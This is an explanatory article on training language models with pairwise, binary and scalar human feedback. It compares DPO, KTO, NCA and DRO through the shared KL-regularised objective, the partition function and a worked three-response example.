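# Training on pairwise, binary and scalar human feedback with one alignment objective

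## What do pairwise, binary and scalar feedback tell a training algorithm?

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then train it further on judgements of its responses so that it answers people helpfully and safely instead of merely continuing their text. Researchers call this stage alignment. The judgements come in three main forms. In pairwise feedback, a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Binary feedback is a good-or-bad label on a single response, such as a click on the thumbs-up button in a chat window. Scalar feedback is a numerical rating of a single response, say from 0 to 4. Binary and scalar feedback are together called pointwise feedback because each label applies to one response.

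Most training objectives (the formulas that turn labels into changes in the model) accept only one of these forms. A team with a million thumbs-ups and ten thousand comparisons has to drop one set, convert it, or train in separate stages. Several proposals would remove that choice. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), for instance, presents a single framework for pairwise, binary and score-based feedback. How well any such framework can work depends on what information the labels contain.

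### The objective that the labels serve

Two models take part in alignment. The policy, written π, is the language model in training. The reference model, πref, is a frozen copy that the policy should stay close to, usually the policy itself as it stood before alignment began. A reward r(x, y) is a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x. Most alignment methods then share one goal, which is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

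E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, averaged over the responses that the policy produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because a learned reward is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to. Without it, the policy can drift away from such text or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey that extends to much newer reinforcement-learning methods, starts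 from the same objective.

A small example makes the quantities concrete, and later sections return to it. Suppose that one prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Rating (0 to 1) | Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | up |
| B | 0.3 | 0.75 | up |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | down |

When people compare the responses in pairs, they prefer A to B 80% of the time, A to C 90% of the time and B to C 70% of the time.

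Take the ratings as rewards and set β to 1. The reference model, left alone, earns an average reward of 0.775 and pays no penalty. A policy that always answers A earns a reward of 1, but its divergence is log 2, about 0.69, so its total drops to 0.31. The best policy lies somewhere between these, and there is an exact formula for it:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The left-hand side is the probability that the best policy gives to response y. It equals the reference probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), which rises with the reward, and divided by the partition function Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, the factors are 2.72, 2.12 and 1.28, Z(x) is 2.25, and the best policy gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.604, 0.282 and 0.114. Its total is 0.81, slightly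 above the reference policy's 0.775. With β at 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is smaller, and the best policy gives A 0.953, B 0.047 and C a probability close to zero.

The proof starts by rewriting the objective for one prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect β log Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest exactly when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for π* to train a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, a method called DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DPO through the same formula. Z(x) is easy to compute for three responses but infeasible to compute for all the texts a language model could write, which is a problem mostly for single-response labels.

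### From comparisons to rewards

If people could simply write down r(x, y), the rest would be engineering. They give labels instead, and something has to connect the labels to the reward. For comparisons the usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Run backwards, the formula turns preference rates into gaps. In the example, A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and B's exceeds C's by 0.85. Those two gaps add up to 2.23, which predicts that A beats C 90.3% of the time. The rate in the example is 90%, so the three rates fit the model almost perfectly. Nothing guarantees that real ones will.

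Pairwise comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not their absolute level. Rewards of 2.23, 0.85 and 0 for A, B and C fit these preferences exactly as well as 102.23, 100.85 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. So a method that uses only pairs doesn't need the absolute level within a prompt, but the level matters when comparing scores across prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that under a Bradley–Terry reward model, a response with reward 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with reward 2 on another. A reward model that learns to predict ratings avoids this if the raters used the scale consistently, because a 4 then has the same meaning on every prompt.

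A single comparison also doesn't show how strongly the annotator prefers one answer to the other. The 80% in the example comes from many judgements. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how much the judgements disagree, which is a slightly odd proxy. If two answers are identical except for a typo and everybody picks the clean one, the implied gap in reward is infinite, though nobody thinks the difference is large.

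### What the datasets hold and what they cost

Anthropic-HH is a widely used dataset of pairwise comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers who wanted help chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one, so those choices have to be reversed when training for harmlessness. Three rounds of collection produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Labelling takes little extra effort, because workers have to pick a reply anyway to continue the conversation. The labels are noisy, though, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The interface also recorded how strong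 each preference was, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally in training.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. An experiment on this dataset therefore shows how an objective handles scalar labels, but much less about how it handles human raters. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, mistakenly lists the scores as human ratings.

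HelpSteer2 contains human ratings at a comparable level of detail, but each label took far more work. The chip company NVIDIA, through a contractor, engaged about 1,000 annotators, who rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. At least three people rated each response, 3.41 on average, and the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations. This left 21,362 rated responses, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Discarding annotations improved agreement. For helpfulness, Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.791 in the final dataset.

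The ratings format alone does not seem to explain that low starting point. The HelpSteer2 annotators also compared the two responses to each prompt, straight after rating them, and their initial agreement on the comparisons was barely better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a κ of 0.489 for the raw comparisons, in which annotators chose among degrees from "slightly better" to "much better". It reached 0.878 only after heavy filtering, which left 7,118 pairs. The agreement statistics for ratings and comparisons cover different scales, so they are only roughly comparable. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes ratings as the noisier kind of label, because annotators use scales inconsistently, but the HelpSteer2 results suggest that careful comparisons do not take much less work to collect than careful ratings.

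*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, to both rate and compare the same set of responses. The 24,600 ratings cost $150 and the 46,500 comparisons cost $600, or about 0.6 and 1.3 cents per label. Comparisons cost more per label almost entirely because each one was run twice, with the order of the responses reversed, to catch a bias towards one position. The number of labels adds more to the expense, since five responses to a prompt need five ratings but make ten pairs. With human annotators, difficulty matters as well as price. Bansal and colleagues expect annotators to find it hard to settle on a rating for complex requests, such as a poem in Shakespearean style, but easy to pick the better of two attempts.

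Binary labels are probably the cheapest of the three to collect. *KTO* (2024) introduced a method for training on them and describes such data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. The method was designed in the hope that more data could make up for a weaker signal. The UNA paper also calls pairs costly and thumbs-up labels easier to get. This is plausible, since users can rate a response during normal use and nobody has to produce a second one for comparison.

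Each rating in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 applies to a single response, but the raters saw more than one response to each prompt. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored all four answers to a prompt together. HelpSteer2 annotators rated two answers in succession, a method the team adopted because it gave better-calibrated scores. A user who gives a thumbs-up in a chat window typically sees only one answer and has no other to compare it with.

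### What conversion loses, and what it has to invent

Ratings can be converted to pairs by preferring the higher-rated response in each pair. In the example, ratings of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 for responses A, B and C become A over B, B over C and A over C. Ratings of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 would produce the same pairs, even though all three responses would be bad. The conversion discards both the size of the gaps between ratings and their overall level.

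Converting ratings to pairs also discards ties. To make pairs for DPO, the HelpSteer2 team dropped every prompt whose two responses had the same helpfulness score, which left 7,221 training pairs out of roughly 10,150. In the direct comparisons that annotators made alongside their ratings, preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with differences in helpfulness, yet annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. A five-point scale is too coarse to separate two decent answers that a direct comparison separates easily. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that pairs made from the ratings trained Bradley–Terry reward models rather poorly. They suspect that people think differently when rating responses one by one than when ranking them, in which case a better conversion rule would not have helped.

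Some evidence suggests that the lost magnitudes matter little. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a later dataset with preferences, scores and written comments, and finds that binary preferences already hold most of the information, with scores adding only modestly. However, the analysis measures how well each signal recovers the annotators' aggregated preference, so preferences would be expected to do well. A method that depends on knowing whether a response is good at all would need a different test.

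Converting pairs to good/bad labels causes a different problem. The standard method labels the winner of each comparison good and the loser bad, so a response's label depends on which other response it was compared with, but the converted data doesn't record that other response. Suppose annotators compare each pair in the example ten times. A wins 17 of its 20 comparisons and C wins 4, so A's labels are mostly good and C's are mostly bad, as they should be. B wins 9 of 20. It gets more bad labels than good ones, even though users gave it a thumbs-up, only because half of its comparisons were against A. If annotators had compared B only with C, 70% of B's labels would have been good.

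Breaking preference pairs into separate binary labels discards information, but surprisingly, this often seems not to hurt. *KTO* reports results as good as DPO's or better on the same preference data after breaking up the pairs, and offers as one explanation that its method tends to ignore noisy and contradictory examples. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports similar results for reward models. In its experiments on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which used a strong reward model to judge quality, models that classify responses generally beat Bradley–Terry models. A given method may not have been using the discarded information well anyway. These results reflect current methods and noisy data, so they don't justify treating the labels as interchangeable.

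Converting a poorer label into a richer one means adding information that nobody recorded. Turning thumbs into pairs requires assuming that every response with a thumbs-up beats every response with a thumbs-down, and even then A and B yield no pair because both have a thumbs-up. The pairs also need two responses to the same prompt, which are rare in chat logs. Comparisons across prompts are possible in principle, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* finds that they train better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, but somebody has to collect them. Turning thumbs into ratings requires inventing two numbers, such as 1 and 0, and assuming how good a response must be before people click "up". Any threshold between 0.25 and 0.75 fits the thumbs in the example.

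Converting pairwise comparisons into ratings requires a model such as Bradley–Terry, plus a zero point and a unit. In the example, the ratings place B 0.25 below A and C 0.5 below B, so the second gap is twice the first. Under Bradley–Terry, the comparisons imply gaps of 1.39 and 0.85, so the first gap is larger. Rescaling the ratings does not fix this. Multiplying them by three gives the correct 90% for A over C, but it gives 68% for A over B and 82% for B over C, where the observed rates are 80% and 70%. Anyone who wants one reward behind both sets of labels has to make an assumption, which the labels alone cannot supply, about why they differ, perhaps that people use the top of the rating scale too generously.

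### Three strengths of unification

A claim to unify the three kinds of feedback can mean quite different things, and naming these meanings makes the proposals in later sections easier to judge.

The weakest form of a single objective is a shared reward, which each label type trains through its own loss. For example, comparisons can use a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, ratings can use the squared error of a predicted rating, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels can use a classification loss. HelpSteer2-Preference does this for two of the three types by training a reward model on ratings and then on comparisons. Developers still have to decide how much weight to give each loss.

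A shared loss must convert every label into a single score and use that score in one formula. The 80% preference for A over B, the thumbs-down for C and B's rating of 0.75 would all have to be converted to a common scale, so the assumptions behind that conversion become part of the objective.

Mixed training is the strongest requirement: a single run must use independently collected labels of all three types and produce a better policy as a result. Meeting it depends on the design of the experiment as much as on the mathematics. A research group can convert one set of ratings into pairwise preferences and into thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, then show that its objective learns from each version. But labels made from the same ratings agree by construction. Labels from different people under different instructions can disagree, as the example's ratings and preference rates do about B, and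 only a run that trains on both has to handle the conflict.

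## Why does each established method accept only some kinds of feedback?

Attempts to write a single objective mostly respond to three earlier methods: DPO (2023) for comparisons, KTO (2024) for good/bad labels and NCA (2024) for ratings. All three are forms of direct alignment, which means that they train the policy on the feedback data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They also share one ingredient, the implicit reward:

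r̂(y) = β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))

The implicit reward of a response y is positive if the policy gives y a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the policy gives it a lower one. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero.

The methods differ in how a label changes the policy. In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Wang and colleagues write the update of any such method as a coefficient multiplied by ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. A positive coefficient raises the probability of y and a negative one lowers it. If the coefficient is zero, or is the same for a good label and a bad one, the model learns nothing from the label. We can therefore use the coefficient to see what happens when a method receives the wrong kind of feedback.

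### DPO needs a second response to the same prompt

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy π*. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward of the best policy, and running the two models on one response is enough to compute such a term. The second term is infeasible to compute because it contains Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. With y₁ as the preferred response and y₂ as the rejected one, the loss is

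L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) gives the gradient of this loss. The coefficient is β · σ(r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁)) for the preferred response y₁ and its negative for the rejected response y₂. Both have size 0.5β at the start of training. The size falls to 0.1β when r̂(y₁) exceeds r̂(y₂) by 2.2, and rises to 0.9β when it trails by 2.2. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little, while pairs that it ranks badly wrong keep almost their full weight. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it gives mislabelled pairs the most weight.

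Repeated judgements of the same pair reduce the problem. In the running example, the opposing updates for A and B balance when r̂(A) − r̂(B) reaches 1.39, the Bradley–Terry gap for an 80% preference. With only one judgement per pair, the updates never balance, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

DPO cannot use a lone thumbs-up for response A because its loss subtracts one response's implicit reward from another's. Using A in both places makes the difference zero and the two coefficients cancel, so the policy doesn't change. Borrowing a response from another prompt doesn't help either, because each prompt has its own Z(x) and the two Z(x) terms no longer cancel. In the UNA paper, Wang and colleagues also say that DPO is restricted to pairs because Z(x) cannot be estimated directly. Binary classifier optimization, covered in a later section, avoids the restriction by training on an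 upper bound of the DPO loss.

DPO can use ratings only after they are converted to pairs, which discards the size of the gaps between them. In the example, the pairs A over B and A over C both start with a coefficient of 0.5β, because the coefficient depends on the gap in the policy's implicit rewards, not on the gap in the ratings. The loss also stays the same if the implicit rewards of both responses rise or fall by the same amount, a weakness that Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination.

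### KTO replaces the second response with a reference point

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed prospect theory, an account of how people value uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive to further changes as the gain or loss grows, and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. In their experiments with monetary gambles, the median weight on losses was 2.25 times the weight on gains. *KTO* keeps the general shape of their value function but builds it from the logistic function, because the exponent in the original formula makes training numerically unstable.

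For a single labelled response, the loss is

L_KTO = λ_D · [1 − σ(r̂(y) − βz₀)] if the label is good

L_KTO = λ_U · [1 − σ(βz₀ − r̂(y))] if the label is bad

Here z₀ is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U weight desirable and undesirable responses. Let u = r̂(y) − βz₀ be the distance from the reference point. Differentiating the loss gives a coefficient of λ_D · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) for a desirable response and −λ_U · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) for an undesirable one. With both weights at 1, the coefficient's size is 0.25β at the reference point, 0.09β at a distance of 2.2 in either direction, and less than 0.01β at a distance of 5.

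KTO keeps little of prospect theory's loss aversion. The weights on good and bad examples, λ_D and λ_U, are both 1 by default. *KTO* recommends setting them so that the good examples together carry between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as the bad ones, which if anything is the reverse of loss aversion. The weights are more useful for imbalanced data. With one good example for every ten bad ones, *KTO* recommends leaving λ_U at 1 and setting λ_D between 10 and 15. In one test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still outperformed DPO after the experimenters discarded 90% of the good examples.

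That test started from preference pairs, so KTO may have benefited from having both halves of each comparison. Another experiment used KTO to train Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset with only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. The resulting model beat the dataset's target answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO with full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points, so the result is better evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs than that it is superior to DPO.

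The loss cannot take a rating as input. *KTO* suggests labeling every response above some threshold good and every response below it bad, and giving more weight to ratings far from the threshold. In the example, with the threshold at 0.5, A and B would both be good and A would count for more. But a larger weight only makes training push harder on a response. B's rating of 0.75 would not set a target at which the push should stop. *KTO* leaves the design of a proper loss for scores to future work.

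Repeated good/bad labels run into the same limit. Suppose that a fraction q of the labels on a response are good. If z₀ is held fixed, the average coefficient is

[q · λ_D − (1 − q) · λ_U] · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u))

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the policy, so the direction of the push never changes during training. With equal weights, KTO pushes a response up if most of its labels are good and down if most are bad. When the example's comparisons became good/bad labels, B had 9 good labels out of 20, so KTO pushes it down throughout training, with a tenth of the force it would apply to a response with no good labels. DPO instead stops at a gap that matches the 80% preference rate.

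*KTO* presents its handling of contradictory labels as an advantage. It proves that if a majority prefers response a but the reference model strongly favours response b, the best policy under DPO can still give b the higher probability, whereas KTO's update raises the probability of a relative to b. With a 70% majority and β at 0.1, this happens to DPO only if the reference model favours b by about 4,800 to 1, a large ratio but one easily reached between two long texts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets DPO's final policy against KTO's next update. DPO's first update also raises the probability of a relative to b, but the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps b ahead in the end.

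The benefit of two-sided saturation is less clear. *KTO* proves that an example's influence vanishes as its implicit reward moves far from the reference point in either direction. A response labelled good but with a very low implicit reward may be mislabelled, in which case ignoring it helps, but it may also be a correct example that is hard to learn. Guo and colleagues worry about the second possibility, suggesting that updates on earlier data can make the policy forget good responses that come up later in training, when KTO's gradient is too small to recover them. They suggest this might explain why KTO's responses grew longer in their experiments.

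The KTO experiments provide evidence on the other side. Replacing the logistic function with its logarithm, which saturates on one side like DPO's loss, lowered the score by 11.0 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and by 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This is a direct comparison, while Guo and colleagues hypothesize about the cause of a result. But it covers one model and one dataset, and I don't expect the answer to be the same for clean and noisy labels.

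Newer methods still build on KTO. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models that write code using a loss based on KTO's, with the same two weights and the same kind of reference point.

### What z₀ measures

*KTO* defines z₀ as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for a given prompt, based on the idea that people judge a response against everything else the model might have said. If training bluntly raises the implicit rewards of good responses, the divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to learn what specifically makes the response good.

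Computing the divergence properly would require sampling new responses from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead uses the responses already in a microbatch, the small group of examples that the hardware processes together. It pairs each prompt with the next prompt's response, and the last prompt with the first response. The estimate is the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative, and every example in the microbatch shares it. For example, if three pairs give −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.1. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a different objective for pairs, describes the same procedure.

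The mismatch is deliberate because annotators' examples are often unusually good or bad, which would make their own log-ratios unrepresentative. *KTO* acknowledges that the estimate is biased. It also holds z₀ constant when computing the gradient, so z₀ affects how strong an update is, while the label alone determines its direction. Removing z₀ still lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Setting z₀ to zero is reasonable when the reference model has already learned to imitate the same good responses, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero anyway.

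*UFT* (2024), a follow-up to UNA, describes KTO as estimating the partition function Z(x) from multiple responses to the same prompt. This doesn't match KTO's definition, in which z₀ is a divergence, not a partition function, and the responses used to estimate it belong to other prompts.

There is a connection between the two quantities, which may explain the description. For the best policy π*, the KL divergence equals the average reward divided by β, minus log Z(x). In the example with β at 1, the average reward is 0.844 and log Z(x) is 0.811, so the divergence is only about 0.03. Subtracting βz₀ from the implicit reward then gives

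r̂(y) − βz₀ = r(x, y) − (average reward under π*)

Z(x) cancels out, much as it does in DPO, so an exact z₀ would remove the need to know Z(x). A shared estimate cannot cancel Z(x) for every prompt, because Z(x) varies between prompts and the estimate is a single number for the whole microbatch.

### NCA divides a fixed weight among several responses

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, designed NCA for prompts that come with K responses and a rating for each. They derive it from a guessing game. Somebody draws a response either from the best policy π* or from the reference model, with equal odds, and the task is to guess which model produced it. High-reward responses are more likely to have come from π*. The exact probability is exp(r/α)/(Z(x) + exp(r/α)), where α plays the part that β played in the formula for the best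 policy. Fitting the implicit rewards to these probabilities leads to the loss

L_NCA = −Σᵢ [wᵢ log σ(r̂(yᵢ)) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂(yᵢ))]

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

The weights wᵢ are a softmax of the ratings, so they are positive, add up to one and are larger for higher ratings. The first term in the loss raises the implicit reward of a response and the second lowers it. Their combined coefficient is β · [wᵢ σ(−r̂(yᵢ)) − (1/K) σ(r̂(yᵢ))]. At the start of training this equals β(wᵢ − 1/K)/2, so responses with weights above 1/K become more likely and those with weights below it become less likely.

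The coefficient reaches zero when r̂(yᵢ) = log(K · wᵢ). In the example, with α at 1, the weights for A, B and C are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21, and the implicit rewards settle at 0.29, 0.04 and −0.46. Unlike in KTO, the ratings determine where each implicit reward settles. Under DPO, the best response often becomes less likely during training, and Chen and colleagues emphasise that NCA also prevents this.

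The targets still depend on the other responses. With A present, B's weight was barely above its equal share of one third. Without A, it rises to 0.62, well above an equal share of 0.5. Reducing α to 0.1 has the opposite effect. It gives A 92% of the weight and B only 8%, so NCA pushes B down even though users liked it. Adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing, because the softmax depends only on differences. Three poor responses are therefore treated the same as three excellent ones with the same gaps between their ratings.

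It is hard to say how much the gaps contribute in practice. Chen and colleagues used NCA to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback's four ratings per prompt, and compared the results with standard DPO, which used one pair per prompt. NCA won 59.4% of the comparisons. But DPO trained on three pairs per prompt won 58.1%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from using more of the responses rather than from the size of the ratings. DPO trained on all six possible pairs won only 48.1%, so adding pairs does not always help.

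NCA can use good/bad labels if a prompt has several labeled responses. If responses A and B get a thumbs-up (scored 1) and C gets a thumbs-down (scored 0), then with α at 1, A and B each get a weight of 0.42 and C gets 0.16, so training makes A and B more likely and C less likely. If every response gets a thumbs-up, all the weights equal 1/K and training doesn't change the policy.

The method breaks down completely for the usual case of one response with one label. When K is 1, the softmax has a single term in the numerator and the same term in the denominator:

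w = exp(r/α) / exp(r/α) = 1

When a prompt has only one labelled response (K = 1), its weight is 1 whether the label is a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The loss becomes −log σ(r̂(y)) − log σ(−r̂(y)), which is smallest when r̂(y) is zero. At the start of training, the gradient coefficient is therefore exactly zero. If other examples have since moved the policy, either label pulls it back towards the reference model. Training only on single thumbs-downs would thus leave the policy unchanged, however many there were. Chen and colleagues state their loss only for K greater than 1, so this limits where the loss can be used but is not a mistake in their derivation.

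NCA loses the label when a prompt has only one rated response, because it estimates the partition function Z(x) from the rated responses themselves. The exact weight on the first term of its loss is exp(r/α)/Z(x), which would be larger for a good response than for a bad one if Z(x) were known. With one response, the estimate of Z(x) is exp(r/α), so the weight is 1 whatever the rating r.

InfoNCA, a companion method in the same paper, also can't learn from a single response. It uses the same softmax weights but compares them with a softmax of the implicit rewards. With one response, both softmaxes equal 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the loss is always zero. DPO is the special case of InfoNCA with two responses and α approaching zero, so it needs a second response for the same reason.

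### Who claimed to handle all three types

In May 2025, Guo and colleagues wrote that no unified approach yet accommodated pairwise, binary and scalar feedback seamlessly. They added that KTO and NCA can both be adapted to pairs, either directly or under certain assumptions, but that KTO does not support ratings and NCA is incompatible with binary labels. These limits follow from the losses when each method is used in the ordinary way, but they are less strict than the statement implies. KTO can use a rating to choose a label and a weight, and NCA can use good/bad labels when a prompt has both good and bad responses.

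The historical part of the statement is harder to defend. UNA's first version, from August 2024, already claimed to accept all three types, and the May 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues does not cite it. In the UNA paper, Wang and colleagues made a similar omission when they wrote that nobody had yet aligned models using a prompt, a response and a score, although Chen and colleagues had posted NCA six months earlier. Their claim is partly defensible because NCA needs several scored responses to one prompt, while UNA's proposed loss takes them one at a time. Claiming to accept a label is also weaker than demonstrating that the policy learns the right thing from it, so UNA's formula needs a closer look before UNA can count as a counterexample.

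### How the three losses compare

The following table describes the losses as originally defined, without the workarounds. "Saturates" means the coefficient approaches zero, so further training on the example has almost no effect.

| | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled responses needed per prompt | Two | One, plus responses to other prompts for estimating z₀ | At least two |
| Reference point | The implicit reward of the other response | z₀, one estimate for each microbatch | The log of the average of exp(r/α) over the K responses |
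| Use of a rating's magnitude | None, only the order counts | None | Gaps between ratings set the weights, but their overall level has no effect |
| Where the loss saturates | When the preferred response is far ahead | Far above and far below the reference point | Only far below zero, for responses with almost no weight; otherwise the push stops at log(K · wᵢ) |

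## Why do single-response labels need a constant that comparisons do not?

A rating shows how good one response is, but the probability the policy should give that response also depends on how good the alternatives are. The alternatives affect this probability only through the partition function Z(x). Because Z(x) is unknown, DPO, KTO and NCA all use extra responses to compensate.

### The same rating can require opposite updates

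Rearranged, the formula for the best policy π* gives the target that the implicit reward r̂(y) should reach in training:

target for r̂(y) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The constant β log Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt but usually differs between prompts. When DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, it subtracts one reward from the other, so the constant cancels. With a single response there is no second reward to subtract, so the target stays unknown until the developers find or guess β log Z(x). The next section covers the simplest guess, which is to set Z(x) to 1 for every prompt.

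In the running example, with the ratings as rewards and β = 1, Z(x) is 2.25 and the constant is 0.811. Subtracting the constant from each rating gives the targets.

| Response | Rating | Target for r̂ | Reference probability | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.604 |
| B | 0.75 | −0.061 | 0.3 | 0.282 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.561 | 0.2 | 0.114 |

B has a rating of 0.75 and a thumbs-up, yet its probability should fall slightly, from 0.3 to 0.282, because the probabilities must add up to one and A, the better response, gains some of B's share. A thumbs-up therefore does not by itself mean that a response should become more likely. The constant sets the threshold, so responses with rewards above 0.811 should become more likely and those below it less likely. A pairwise method can reach the same policy without the threshold, because A's target exceeds B's by 0.25,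 the same amount by which A's rating exceeds B's.

The reference model does worse on a second prompt, giving probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to responses with ratings of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Here Z(x) is 1.309 and the constant is only 0.269, so the probability of the response with a rating of 0.75 should rise from 0.2 to 0.324. An algorithm given only the rating of 0.75 cannot determine which of the two updates to make.

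The threshold also depends on β. With a very large β, it approaches the reference model's average reward (0.775 in the original example), and with a very small β, it approaches the best available reward (1). B's rating is below this range, so B should lose probability at any β.

Unlike a rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is enough to determine the direction of the change, but the size still depends on the constant. If a thumbs-up counts as a reward of 1, a thumbs-down counts as 0, and a share p of the reference model's responses would get a thumbs-up, then the constant at β = 1 is log(1 + p(e − 1)). This lies between 0 and 1, so the target is never negative for a thumbs-up and never positive for a thumbs-down. In the example, p is 0.8, and the targets are 0.135 for A and B and −0.865 for C. If only a tenth of the responses were good, the targets would be 0.841 for a good response and −0.159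 for a bad one. A thumbs-up therefore calls for a larger change on a prompt that the reference model usually gets wrong. B falls in the table only because its rating is lower than A's, a difference that thumbs do not record.

### Why sampling does not give the constant

Z(x) equals the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference model, so a developer could estimate it without listing every possible text, by drawing some responses, scoring them and averaging the resulting exponential values. But Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples if a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1.

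The exponential makes this average hard to estimate from samples. At this β, one extra standard deviation of reward multiplies exp(r/β) by about 22,000, which more than offsets the rarity of such responses. Most of the average therefore comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic sample contains one.

The constant is easier to estimate when rewards have an upper limit, but sampling can still fail. Suppose the reference model gives a perfect answer to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and that a perfect answer has a reward of 1 and any other answer has a reward of 0. With β at 0.1, the true constant is 0.31. A developer who samples 100 responses has a 90% chance of seeing no perfect answer, and would then estimate the constant as 0.

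### DRO learns a constant for each prompt

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second neural network to predict the constant from the prompt. They call its output the value V(x) and the method Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO. The loss for one response is

L_DRO = ½ · [r(x, y) − V(x) − r̂(y)]²

The bracket is zero when the implicit reward equals the explicit reward minus the constant V(x), as the formula for the best policy requires. The update makes y more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. Meanwhile, V(x) moves towards the average of r(x, y) − r̂(y) over the responses in the data.

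In the example, every implicit reward starts at zero. If the responses in the data come from the reference model, the best initial V(x) is their average reward, 0.775. The brackets are then 0.225 for A, −0.025 for B and −0.525 for C, so the loss already pushes B down slightly. As the policy changes, V(x) rises to 0.811 and the pushes stop at the targets in the table. Repeated labels on the same response average out because the loss is a squared error, whereas KTO keeps pushing in the direction of the majority.

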